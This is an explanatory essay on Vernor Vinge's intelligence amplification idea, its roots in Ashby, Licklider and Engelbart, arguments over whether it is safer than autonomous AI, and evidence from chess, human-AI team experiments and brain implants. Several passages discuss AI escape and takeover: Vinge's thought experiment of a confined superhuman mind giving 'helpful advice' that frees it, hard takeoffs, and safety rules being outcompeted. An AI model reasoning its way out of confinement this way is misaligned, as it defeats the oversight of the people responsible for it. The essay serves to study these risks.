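# Vernor Vinge's intelligence amplification route, and whether it is safer than autonomous AI

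## What Vinge proposed in 1993

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of technology to improve people's intellectual abilities. In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed it as a way to reach greater-than-human intelligence. The better-known way is to build an autonomous AI, a machine that pursues tasks by making its own decisions, without a person taking part in its thinking. In Vinge's alternative, the person remains part of the system, and interfaces, computer networks and human-computer teams improve until people and technology together outperform any unaided human mind.

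Vinge began *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) hoping that intelligence amplification (IA) would make the transition safer, but he did not conclude that it was the safer route. After going through the IA projects, he wrote that "about all I am sure of is that they should be considered". He thought they might give people more options, but some of them looked frightening to him in their own right.

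Vinge was a mathematics professor and hard science fiction writer, and Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits him with introducing the concept of the technological singularity. He wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in Ohio in March 1993. The foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), describes a meeting for people interested in "speculative far-term concepts". The essay is similarly speculative, with arguments, analogies and suggestions for research but no experiments or formal model.

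### Where the idea came from

The idea of intelligence amplification was nearly forty years old when Vinge took it up. W. Ross Ashby was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive lists intelligence amplification among his best-known contributions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby reasoned that solving a problem largely means picking the right item from a set of possibilities. A person who builds or chooses a suitable machine can do far more selecting than he could directly, much as a crane driver can do more lifting. So it should be possible to amplify intellectual power, like physical power.

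In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he described the human-computer team as an interim arrangement that might be useful for 10, 15 or 500 years.

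Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The clerk redraws the hillside site from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. People joked during the study that Engelbart was after an "intelligence amplifier". He first rejected the term, which he traced to Ashby, but later accepted it on the understanding that it did not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence. In his view, the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person together with language, tools and methods.

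Vinge's reference list includes none of these three authors, and he introduced IA as his name for the approach he contrasted with AI. Licklider and Engelbart wanted people to solve harder problems, and Vinge added the idea that the same kind of work could lead to what he called the Singularity.

### The Singularity and four ways to reach it

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought prediction fails. He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first wrote about it in print in *Omni* in January 1983. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress speeding up, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part.

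Vinge expected prediction to fail because of a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge applied this argument to superhuman intelligence however it arose. He compared the speedup to that of humans over natural selection. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world.

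He named four means by which it could come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them can reasonably count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect

All of these except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. More specifically, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

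Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, and a minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware could be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

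### Why Vinge looked for another route

Vinge thought the period after the Singularity could be very bad for people, with physical extinction as one possibility. He argued that neither trying to prevent the Singularity nor trying to control the new intelligence would work.

Vinge argued that a ban would fail because of competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so those who forbid it only ensure that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

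The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. A mind that is merely faster, which Vinge called weakly superhuman, is also the easier case. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

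The other form of control is to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

Vinge offered no cases to support these arguments, and they are not equally strong. The prisoner in the house already wants to get out, but the thought experiment gives no reason why a machine would. The argument about rules assumes that safety always reduces ability, which may be true of only some rules. The argument from competition seems the strongest, but if nobody can stop autonomous AI, then IA cannot replace it and can at best arrive earlier or alongside it.

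Vinge concluded that people cannot prevent the Singularity but have some freedom over its initial conditions, because they are the ones who start it. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small nudge can set off. IA was one candidate for the right nudge, though he thought it might not be clear which nudge that was.

### Why IA might be the easier road

Vinge also thought IA was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that building on the human mind, in which the hardest development problems are already solved, would be easier than working out what human beings are and then building a machine that is all of that. He cited a precedent from biology, which he called conjectural. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive based on crystal growth, and Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism,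 in which organisms live to each other's benefit, is the great driving force in evolution.

He believed IA was already under way, mostly without its developers recognising it, because every improvement in how people find and share information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even an offline one, could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test, but he did not report anyone trying it.

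This argument assumes that people must understand what a mind is before they can build AI. But Vinge's own essay contains a counterexample, in which the Singularity arrives and startled researchers protest that they "were just tweaking some parameters". If people can create machine intelligence by accident, without understanding it, the head start that IA gets from the human brain matters much less.

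Vinge stated that he was not proposing that AI research "be ignored or less funded", since work on AI would often have applications in IA, and vice versa. (The version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has only "ignored".) He wanted people to recognise that network and interface research was as profound as AI, and potentially as wild.

### The projects

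Vinge listed seven projects that computer science departments could take up at the time. Each divides the work between person and machine, though he described the division in more detail for some projects than for others.

Vinge began with problems that people normally leave entirely to machines, such as hill-climbing. A hill-climbing program makes small changes to a candidate solution and keeps the ones that improve it, like a walker in fog who looks for a summit by always stepping upward. With many variables, the landscape becomes very strange, and the walker can easily get stuck on a minor peak. Vinge suggested giving a human teammate displays and controls for this landscape, so that the person could add intuition to the computer's calculations.

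In art, the machine would generate the graphics and the person would supply the aesthetic sense. Computer aids for artists were already common, but they served as labour-saving tools. Vinge wanted to explicitly merge the abilities of person and machine, and he praised Karl Sims's work on interactive evolution as a step in that direction.

Vinge proposed allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments. The programs of 1993 could already beat almost all human players, and he asked how a person could use that power to get something still better, though he did not say exactly what the person would add. He argued that allowing such teams could help IA research as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI. Organisers later took up his suggestion.

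The simplest item on Vinge's list was access to computers and networks away from a desk, so that people could use them wherever they were thinking. He noted that commercial interest was already driving this work, and smartphones have since made such access ordinary.

Vinge thought decision support systems, which give people information to help them make a choice, were too much like oracles. The program informed the user, and he wanted the user to guide the program as well.

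For groups, Vinge proposed using local networks to make teams that are more effective than their individual members, and treating each team as a "combination organism". Software would help the team stay on its subject, make shared databases easier to use, and separate members' expertise from their egos. Vinge compared the task to inventing a "Rules of Order" for such teams. He meant the proposal only for working teams, because in a political meeting the same software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

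Vinge saw the fastest progress in the Internet, and he wrote that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else. The network provides the connections, archives and speed, and millions of human users provide the intelligence. His evidence was USENET, an early network of discussion groups. He believed that computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity without the help their administrators got there.

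### Direct links to the brain

Vinge then turned to connecting computers with the nervous system, long a subject of science fiction, including some of his own early work. He started with prosthetic limbs. These had a market, and engineers could already make devices that pass signals between nerves and silicon.

Vinge thought a direct link into the brain was feasible if it carried little data. People learn flexibly, so the device might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had only menu-driven interfaces.

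Plugging into the optic nerve might give about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much. Researchers would have to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. This would only take over a channel the brain already has, and adding a new high-bandwidth channel is far harder. Vinge wrote that sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

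That led him to suggest experiments on animal embryos. If the grid were present while the brain was still forming, the brain might develop connections to it. He expected no IA success in the first years of such research, but thought it might eventually produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

The bandwidth figures are rough estimates that Vinge did not derive, and they measure only how much data a connection could carry. A healthy person already takes in a great deal of data through the eyes, so a faster connection would not by itself make anyone think better.

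### Two senses of intelligence amplification

In 1993, Vinge used "intelligence amplification" (IA) to refer mainly to interfaces and networks. He listed biological improvement of the human intellect as a separate means of reaching the Singularity and proposed no project for it, except perhaps the embryo experiments. Those are a borderline case because they would alter how a brain grows, and they go well beyond the limit Engelbart set when he accepted the term.

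Many later writers on AI strategy define IA differently. They include biological enhancement, which means raising intelligence by changing the brain or the genome, or they use the term mainly for that. In practice, biological enhancement has little in common with better computer interfaces. An interface depends on the same computers that drive AI forward, and its benefit disappears when the person stops using it. A genetic change needs no computer once made, but its benefit has to wait for a child to grow up. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a good result from a human-computer chess team gives no reason to expect much from gene editing.

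## Why amplifying people might be safer, and why Vinge doubted it

In 1993 Vinge gave his reason for hoping that IA would be safer in a single parenthesis: it lets people take part in the transition themselves. He never set the argument out in order. Pieced together from his essays and talks between 1993 and 2012, it makes four claims:

- A person stays in the system, so the superhuman mind starts out with human values.
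- The change is gradual, which leaves time to plan.
- People's abilities rise along with the technology, so they can follow events and steer them.
- Many people take part, so somebody notices the mistakes.

Vinge also supplied most of the objections.

### Human values, including the bad ones

IA keeps a person in the system by definition. Whether that makes the system safer depends on what people are like, which worried Vinge from the start. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the version for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge made the point himself, without mentioning the reviewer.

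Vinge doubted that amplifying people would be safer because millions of years of evolution have left them inclined to treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness may be unnecessary today, because losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But amplification would give the old inclination far more power. Vinge wrote that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

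This is a fair objection to assuming that human values are safe, but a weak argument for machines. A machine without evolved aggression would also lack evolved sympathy, unless its builders managed to supply some. Vinge had also argued earlier in the essay that competition favours dangerous machines over safe ones, in which case we should not expect a benign one. IA's advantage is that people's faults are at least familiar.

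In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) paraphrased the science fiction writer David Brin to describe how human values might stay in charge. The computer would be an extra layer of cortex that supplied processing power, while the biological part supplied desires and goals. Two years later he told an audience that people have always been best at "wanting things". This division of labour is close to Licklider's. Its weakness is that a person who sets the goals but cannot follow the reasoning has to choose among options the machine has prepared. Human goals stay in charge only while the person can still tell whether the results serve them.

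### Whether a growing mind keeps its values

Even if the first amplified people are kind, the last part of Vinge's 1993 essay gives a reason to wonder whether they would stay that way. Vinge imagined the best outcome he could ask for, in which humans become their own successors and the knowledge of their roots tempers whatever injustice occurs. People who chose to remain unaltered would be treated well, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

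Vinge found this future intimidating too. He thought a mind could not live forever unless its capacity kept growing, because otherwise it would only be repeating itself within a few millennia. The later mind would be everything the original was and vastly more, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the original when it looked back.

An amplified mind could remember its earlier self without sharing that self's concerns, just as an adult can remember being six without wanting what a six-year-old wants. If it might stop caring about the person it used to be, it seems even more likely to stop caring about unamplified strangers.

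The problem gets worse if minds can merge, because it is then hard to say whose values the system has kept. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought the new era would not fit the ordinary frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

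Vinge did expect some kind of ethics to apply, and he thought research into IA would help people understand it. He saw a hint of it in a rule he credited to I. J. Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He also wrote that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. But a mind could keep all of those without caring what happens to anyone else.

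These doubts concern extreme amplification and apply little to a person with a better search engine. Vinge did not estimate how much amplification it would take before values began to shift. Going slowly would help only in part. It gives people time to notice a change, but values can still change a lot through steps that each look harmless, because the person judging each new step has already been changed by the earlier ones.

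### Soft and hard takeoffs

In 1993 Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. In his 2003 annotations to the essay, he treated the speed of the transition as an open question and suggested that the value of planning might depend on it. In a hard takeoff, the move to superhuman control would take a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and would allow time for careful experiments.

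The most nightmarish hard takeoff Vinge could think of was an arms race between two states, each with its own crash programme for superhuman power. Decades' worth of espionage might take place in the last few hours, and people might surrender all human judgement to very destructive goals. He did not revise his 1993 doubts about the safety of intelligence amplification.

His estimates of takeoff speed changed over the next two years. In notes for a talk at the USENIX conference that April, Vinge (2005) wrote that a hard takeoff would take a few days or even hours, and called it "tailor made for nightmares". A soft takeoff would now take years, leaving time to plan and to build good feeling with the new entities. By September he was saying that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning signs. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, and found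 it very difficult to be optimistic about one. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or as a marketing coup.

### The case for IA in 2005

That September talk, at the Accelerating Change conference, contains Vinge's fullest case for IA. Vinge (2005) presented it under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff". At this point he counted bioscience as one way to achieve IA, along with computer interfaces. He repeated that banning research is probably futile, and found IA intuitively attractive both by itself and in combination with other routes. He gave three reasons:

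- Thousands of researchers are already working on IA, including many who never think about the Singularity.
- IA could allow researchers to keep up as events slide towards the runaway. This "might not slow the transition", but it could mean that people give events some thoughtful consideration and control.
- IA and the Internet could let very large numbers of thoughtful people attend to the growing complexity, with the hope of providing safe counsel.

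The large number of researchers makes IA practical, but it says little about safety, and AI has plenty of researchers too. Keeping up is the heart of the case, and here Vinge conceded a good deal. He was recommending IA as a way of trying for a soft takeoff while allowing that it might not slow anything down. On this account IA helps people to cope with whatever speed they get. If a takeoff lasts less than 100 hours, they would have to be amplified, and used to it, before it starts. (Amplified researchers might also speed up dangerous AI, which is a separate dispute.)

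Vinge then gave the opposing case, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the back of their brains, which may be unnecessary and even suicidal in present circumstances, and that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He added that if people do turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to be first.

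Vinge accepted everything except the last sentence, and thought any analysis of IA should take the danger into account. The joke's serious point is that most people would trust themselves to go first but have little reason to trust anyone else who said the same.

To reduce the danger, Vinge suggested encouraging public research on IA much more, since nobody can ban secret military research on it, and letting as many people as possible benefit from IA. He saw broad access as more than a matter of democracy and freedom, because he considered humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom" that technology could draw on a little at a time.

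Both remedies work by preventing one person or group from getting far ahead, so that an aggressor meets others of similar ability, though neither makes anyone less aggressive. That seems reasonable where defence is about as easy as attack. Where attack is much easier, wide access also lets more people do serious harm. Public research has a similar limit, because a secret programme can add its own work to everything the public one publishes.

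### Whether people would stay ahead

In *Signs of the singularity*, published in *IEEE Spectrum*'s June 2008 issue on the subject, Vinge (2008) expected the Singularity to come from some combination of five scenarios. Four matched the means he had listed in 1993: AI, IA through computer interfaces, biomedical improvement of the brain, and the Internet together with its users. In the fifth, Digital Gaia, the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

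Vinge again separated biology from IA, although he thought the two had a lot in common. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) abridges the issue's articles, including Vinge's essay, in which he treats the goal of IA as near. He writes that a trained person with a suitable computer could already look very smart. A head-up display that combines Internet search with mathematical and modelling tools might also give the user a kind of synthetic intuition about the surroundings. The abridged essay does not rank the five scenarios by safety.

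Vinge still thought a hard takeoff was possible. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which a research group tries variations on a general theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious code such as the Slammer worm can spread. He also pointed to early humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. If he was right, IA could be gradual and still not protect people, because it would not slow a group working on something else.

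The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then a professor at MIT, was much less worried. According to Zorpette and Horgan, his article in the same issue argues that people need not fear their machines because people will always be a step ahead, putting the technologies used in the machines into their own heads and bodies. He expected machines to improve gradually, generation by generation, while people became mixtures of biology and technology, so that there would be no separate "us" for machines to take over from.

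Brooks had been making this prediction for years. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000) he wrote that merged "robot-people" would be a step ahead of the pure robots. He also imagined schools banning pupils from switching on their neural Internet implants during the American college entrance tests, the SATs. Not long after that, he thought, an implant might be virtually mandatory for a new version of the tests. Access to implants would then be wide, but students would have little choice about getting one.

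Brooks's argument depends on two assumptions, and he gave no reason to expect either to hold. The first is that each advance in machines will soon work inside a person, even though an engineer can install a new part in a robot without surgery or a clinical trial. The second is that a person with the technology will always outperform the technology alone.

Vinge seems to have doubted the second. In 2010 he wrote that "biological life doesn't have legs", observing that even the best networks have only a few billion people to connect, while machines have much more room to grow. He still called people and their near-term enhancements "a form of first-mover", able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. Vinge was therefore hoping for a head start, whereas Brooks had promised a permanent lead. Vinge's claim is easier to defend, but a head start protects people only if they use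 it to arrange something that will still protect them after they lose it.

### Who gets to ride the curve

By 2010 Vinge was also answering people who found IA comforting. He noted that many enthusiasts believed that if they became smarter and smarter, the Singularity might be as easy to understand and navigate as past technological revolutions. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Vinge (2012) recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him the same thing in 1982. Moravec argued that anyone who enhanced his own intelligence in step with the hardware would find the whole thing smooth, and said he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

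The change would be smooth only for the person being amplified. Others might find an amplified Moravec as hard to understand as a machine. Vinge wrote in his 2010 notes that he did not think extreme IA would be "especially safe" if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He added that it could proceed gradually, but did not say what would make it do so.

### Many people watching

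Vinge's hopes shifted towards crowds in these years. In notes for a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) suggested that humanity plus computer networks might be able to guide the other routes "toward safe outcomes". In the 2012 talk he thought this combination had a good chance of being the first to reach superhuman intelligence. Some first movers in the history of life have done terrible things to their potential competitors, but he expected this one to behave better. He thought it would not wipe out the machines, because people cannot resist tinkering with them, and that being profoundly human would make it well placed to guide other developments safely.

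He admitted that he used to look down on crowdsourcing because of biology's limits. He changed his mind because of the "installed base" of seven billion people and the results of some projects. Some players of a protein-folding game could see how proteins fold better than trained molecular biologists, and some of them had no background in biology. Volunteers looking for patterns in very large data sets took less than 100 hours to finish an analysis that the organisers had expected to take a year.

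The organisers of these projects knew what they were looking for, but people watching for danger in a new technology often do not, so the results are weak evidence that crowds would catch the errors that matter. When an audience member asked how the crowd would reduce the risks in practice, Vinge said he was tempted to opt out of answering, because the question's difficulty was one reason to need something as smart as the group mind. He did suggest that the group mind could consider more possibilities and more remedies. Digital Gaia scared him most, because he feared it would make everyday reality as unstable as the financial markets, and he had no opinion on how to deal with that.

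People who notice a mistake may also be unable to stop it. Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban applies to a worried public as much as to a worried government. A crowd catches errors best when its members think independently, and if they merged in the way he described in 1993, fewer separate minds would be left to disagree. He wrote then that even an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind "can be viewed as a nightmare".

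### Gradual and widely shared

If IA is sudden or exclusive, the only claim that still holds is that the system starts with human values, and those are the values of a few people, with nobody able to check them. People have time to plan only if change is gradual. Keeping pace with AI requires both gradual change and wide access, since otherwise only an elite keeps pace and everyone else has to worry about both AI and amplified people. Catching mistakes depends mostly on wide access, though a large group also needs time to understand what it sees.

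IA does not guarantee either condition. Vinge's argument about competition suggests that a state or company with a powerful form of IA would have good reason to hurry and to keep it private. Ordinary computer interfaces have done better so far. Smartphones, whose popularity Vinge called the most spectacular sign of progress in IA in 2011, spread over years to billions of people. But a smartphone would not help anyone keep up with a 100-hour takeoff. The kinds of amplification that might help, such as a direct link to the brain, are much harder to spread widely before they are needed.

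## How well human-computer teams and brain interfaces work

IA can help people keep pace with AI only while the person still improves the team's results, even if IA spreads gradually and reaches everyone. Once the machine does equally well alone, it is an autonomous AI that the person only watches.

### When a team beats its machine

Suppose a person reviews a machine's decisions and can overrule any of them. The team does better than the machine alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling correct decisions.

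In an invented example, a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person corrects 8 of its 20 errors but changes 4 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the team scores 80 + 8 − 4 = 84. A better machine is right in 97 cases. If the person corrects 1 of its 3 errors and again makes 4 right answers wrong, the team scores 97 + 1 − 4 = 94, which is worse than the machine alone.

More generally, let *p* be the share of decisions the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*, which is higher than *p* only when *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is right 80% of the time, the person must be more than 4 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That threshold rises to about 32 at 97% and 999 at 99.9%, so if the machine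 keeps improving and the person's skill doesn't, the person will eventually make the results worse.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where one error could be a disaster, a reviewer who catches it may be worth keeping even if they introduce several minor errors. The arithmetic also covers only checking, whereas Vinge wanted users to guide their programs as well. A person who picks a better problem or approach can add a lot without correcting anything.

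### What happened in chess

Vinge's 1993 project list included chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each had a computer running chess software beside the board. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

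In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with a good way of working could beat strong players with a worse one. This is good evidence for Vinge's idea, but it comes from a single tournament, and the winners mostly contributed skill at managing chess programs.

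Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, according to a chart published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. The best programs are now rated above 3,600, while the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2,882. A 700-point gap gives the program an expected score of about 98%, though this estimate is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

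Human-computer chess teams were clearly stronger than computers alone for about a decade. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program they like. They still choose openings and decide which lines the computer should examine for longer, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so those choices rarely change the result.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

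Chess is an unusually well-defined problem, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone.

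On average, the teams did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The marketing site Martech Zone wrongly cites this figure as proof that teams do worse than both people alone and AI alone. Teams did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64, but on average the people did not help the AI enough to justify the combination.

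The average also combines opposite results. Teaming up gave a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, cites an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the team 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference.

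Teams looked more promising at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected combinations to do quite a bit better.

The meta-analysis is now mostly a historical record, because its experiments end in mid-2023 and many used narrow classifiers that gave a person a single recommendation. Later trials used chatbots and have had mixed results.

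In 2025 researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models had made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. People and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so no doctor could overrule a model's correct answer. That avoids much of the harm in the 100-decision example, but pooling opinions does not make any individual doctor more able.

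People did much less well when they were given a chatbot and left to use it on their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group who used whatever sources they normally would. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. These were older models, but even in 2024 they had medical knowledge that people failed to get from them.

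People can also be wrong about whether a tool is helping. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 246 programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 programmers took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The misjudgement is more worrying, because people working with a computer need to know when to rely on it.

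### Mathematics, software and research in late 2026

The clearest recent case of a person falling behind an AI teammate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the search for the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with tens of astonishing steps, including finding the right length for a chain of mathematical constructions central to the argument.

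Alpöge's early guidance looks like the kind of contribution Vinge had in mind, but nobody ran the same search without him, so there is no way to measure how much difference he made. The case is evidence against the hope that IA lets people keep up with machines, since an expert working closely with one could not keep up with it in his own field. The proof also did not depend on human checking, because volunteers verified it with Lean, a program that tests every logical step.

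People still do a lot in most kinds of work, which have no equivalent of Lean. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, Google reported that its AI research had not significantly accelerated overall and that humans remain involved even where parts of it are becoming automated. That October, Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure covers everything from a brief instruction to hours of work, so it shows how often humans were involved but not how valuable their involvement was.

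A smaller Google project gives a better idea of what the involvement can consist of. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, left the model to look for ways to speed up a large program. After 11 hours it had cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. The engineers released two of its optimisations and rejected four in review. If they judged correctly, the person's share here was large, even though the machine had done nearly all the work. (The post promotes the model, and the engineers did not test what would have happened had they accepted all six.)

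OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar work at another company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents there finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They monitor training runs well but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

Outside tests support this. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. By November the best score was 82%, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The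 models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may be bad at judging when it needs human help.

AI agents seem particularly weak at coming up with new research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. The comparison uses only one human invention, and a good one, so it may make the agents look worse than they are.

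It is unclear how long people will keep this advantage, and companies' own statements conflict. A month after Google's safety report, the head of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The evaluation group METR examined the same question at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

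Checking the AI's work is also getting harder. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or invented facts, which makes the gaps harder to describe. They are probably harder to catch too. In the earlier example, *c* may fall as *p* rises, and both changes would reduce what the person adds.

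### Data rates of brain interfaces

A faster connection between brain and computer might let the person follow more of what the machine does, but today's implants in people carry far less data than either of the brain links Vinge gave figures for in 1993.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, measures how quickly a user can move a cursor to the right square on a grid. Each correct choice counts for more bits when the grid has more squares, and wrong choices lower the score. In 2024 the company reported that its first participant, who is paralysed, had reached 8 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, that is about 49 correct choices a minute after subtracting mistakes. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Some of the implant's threads had pulled back from the participant's brain after surgery, and the company had to change its software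 to recover the lost performance. By January 2026 it had 21 participants in its trials.

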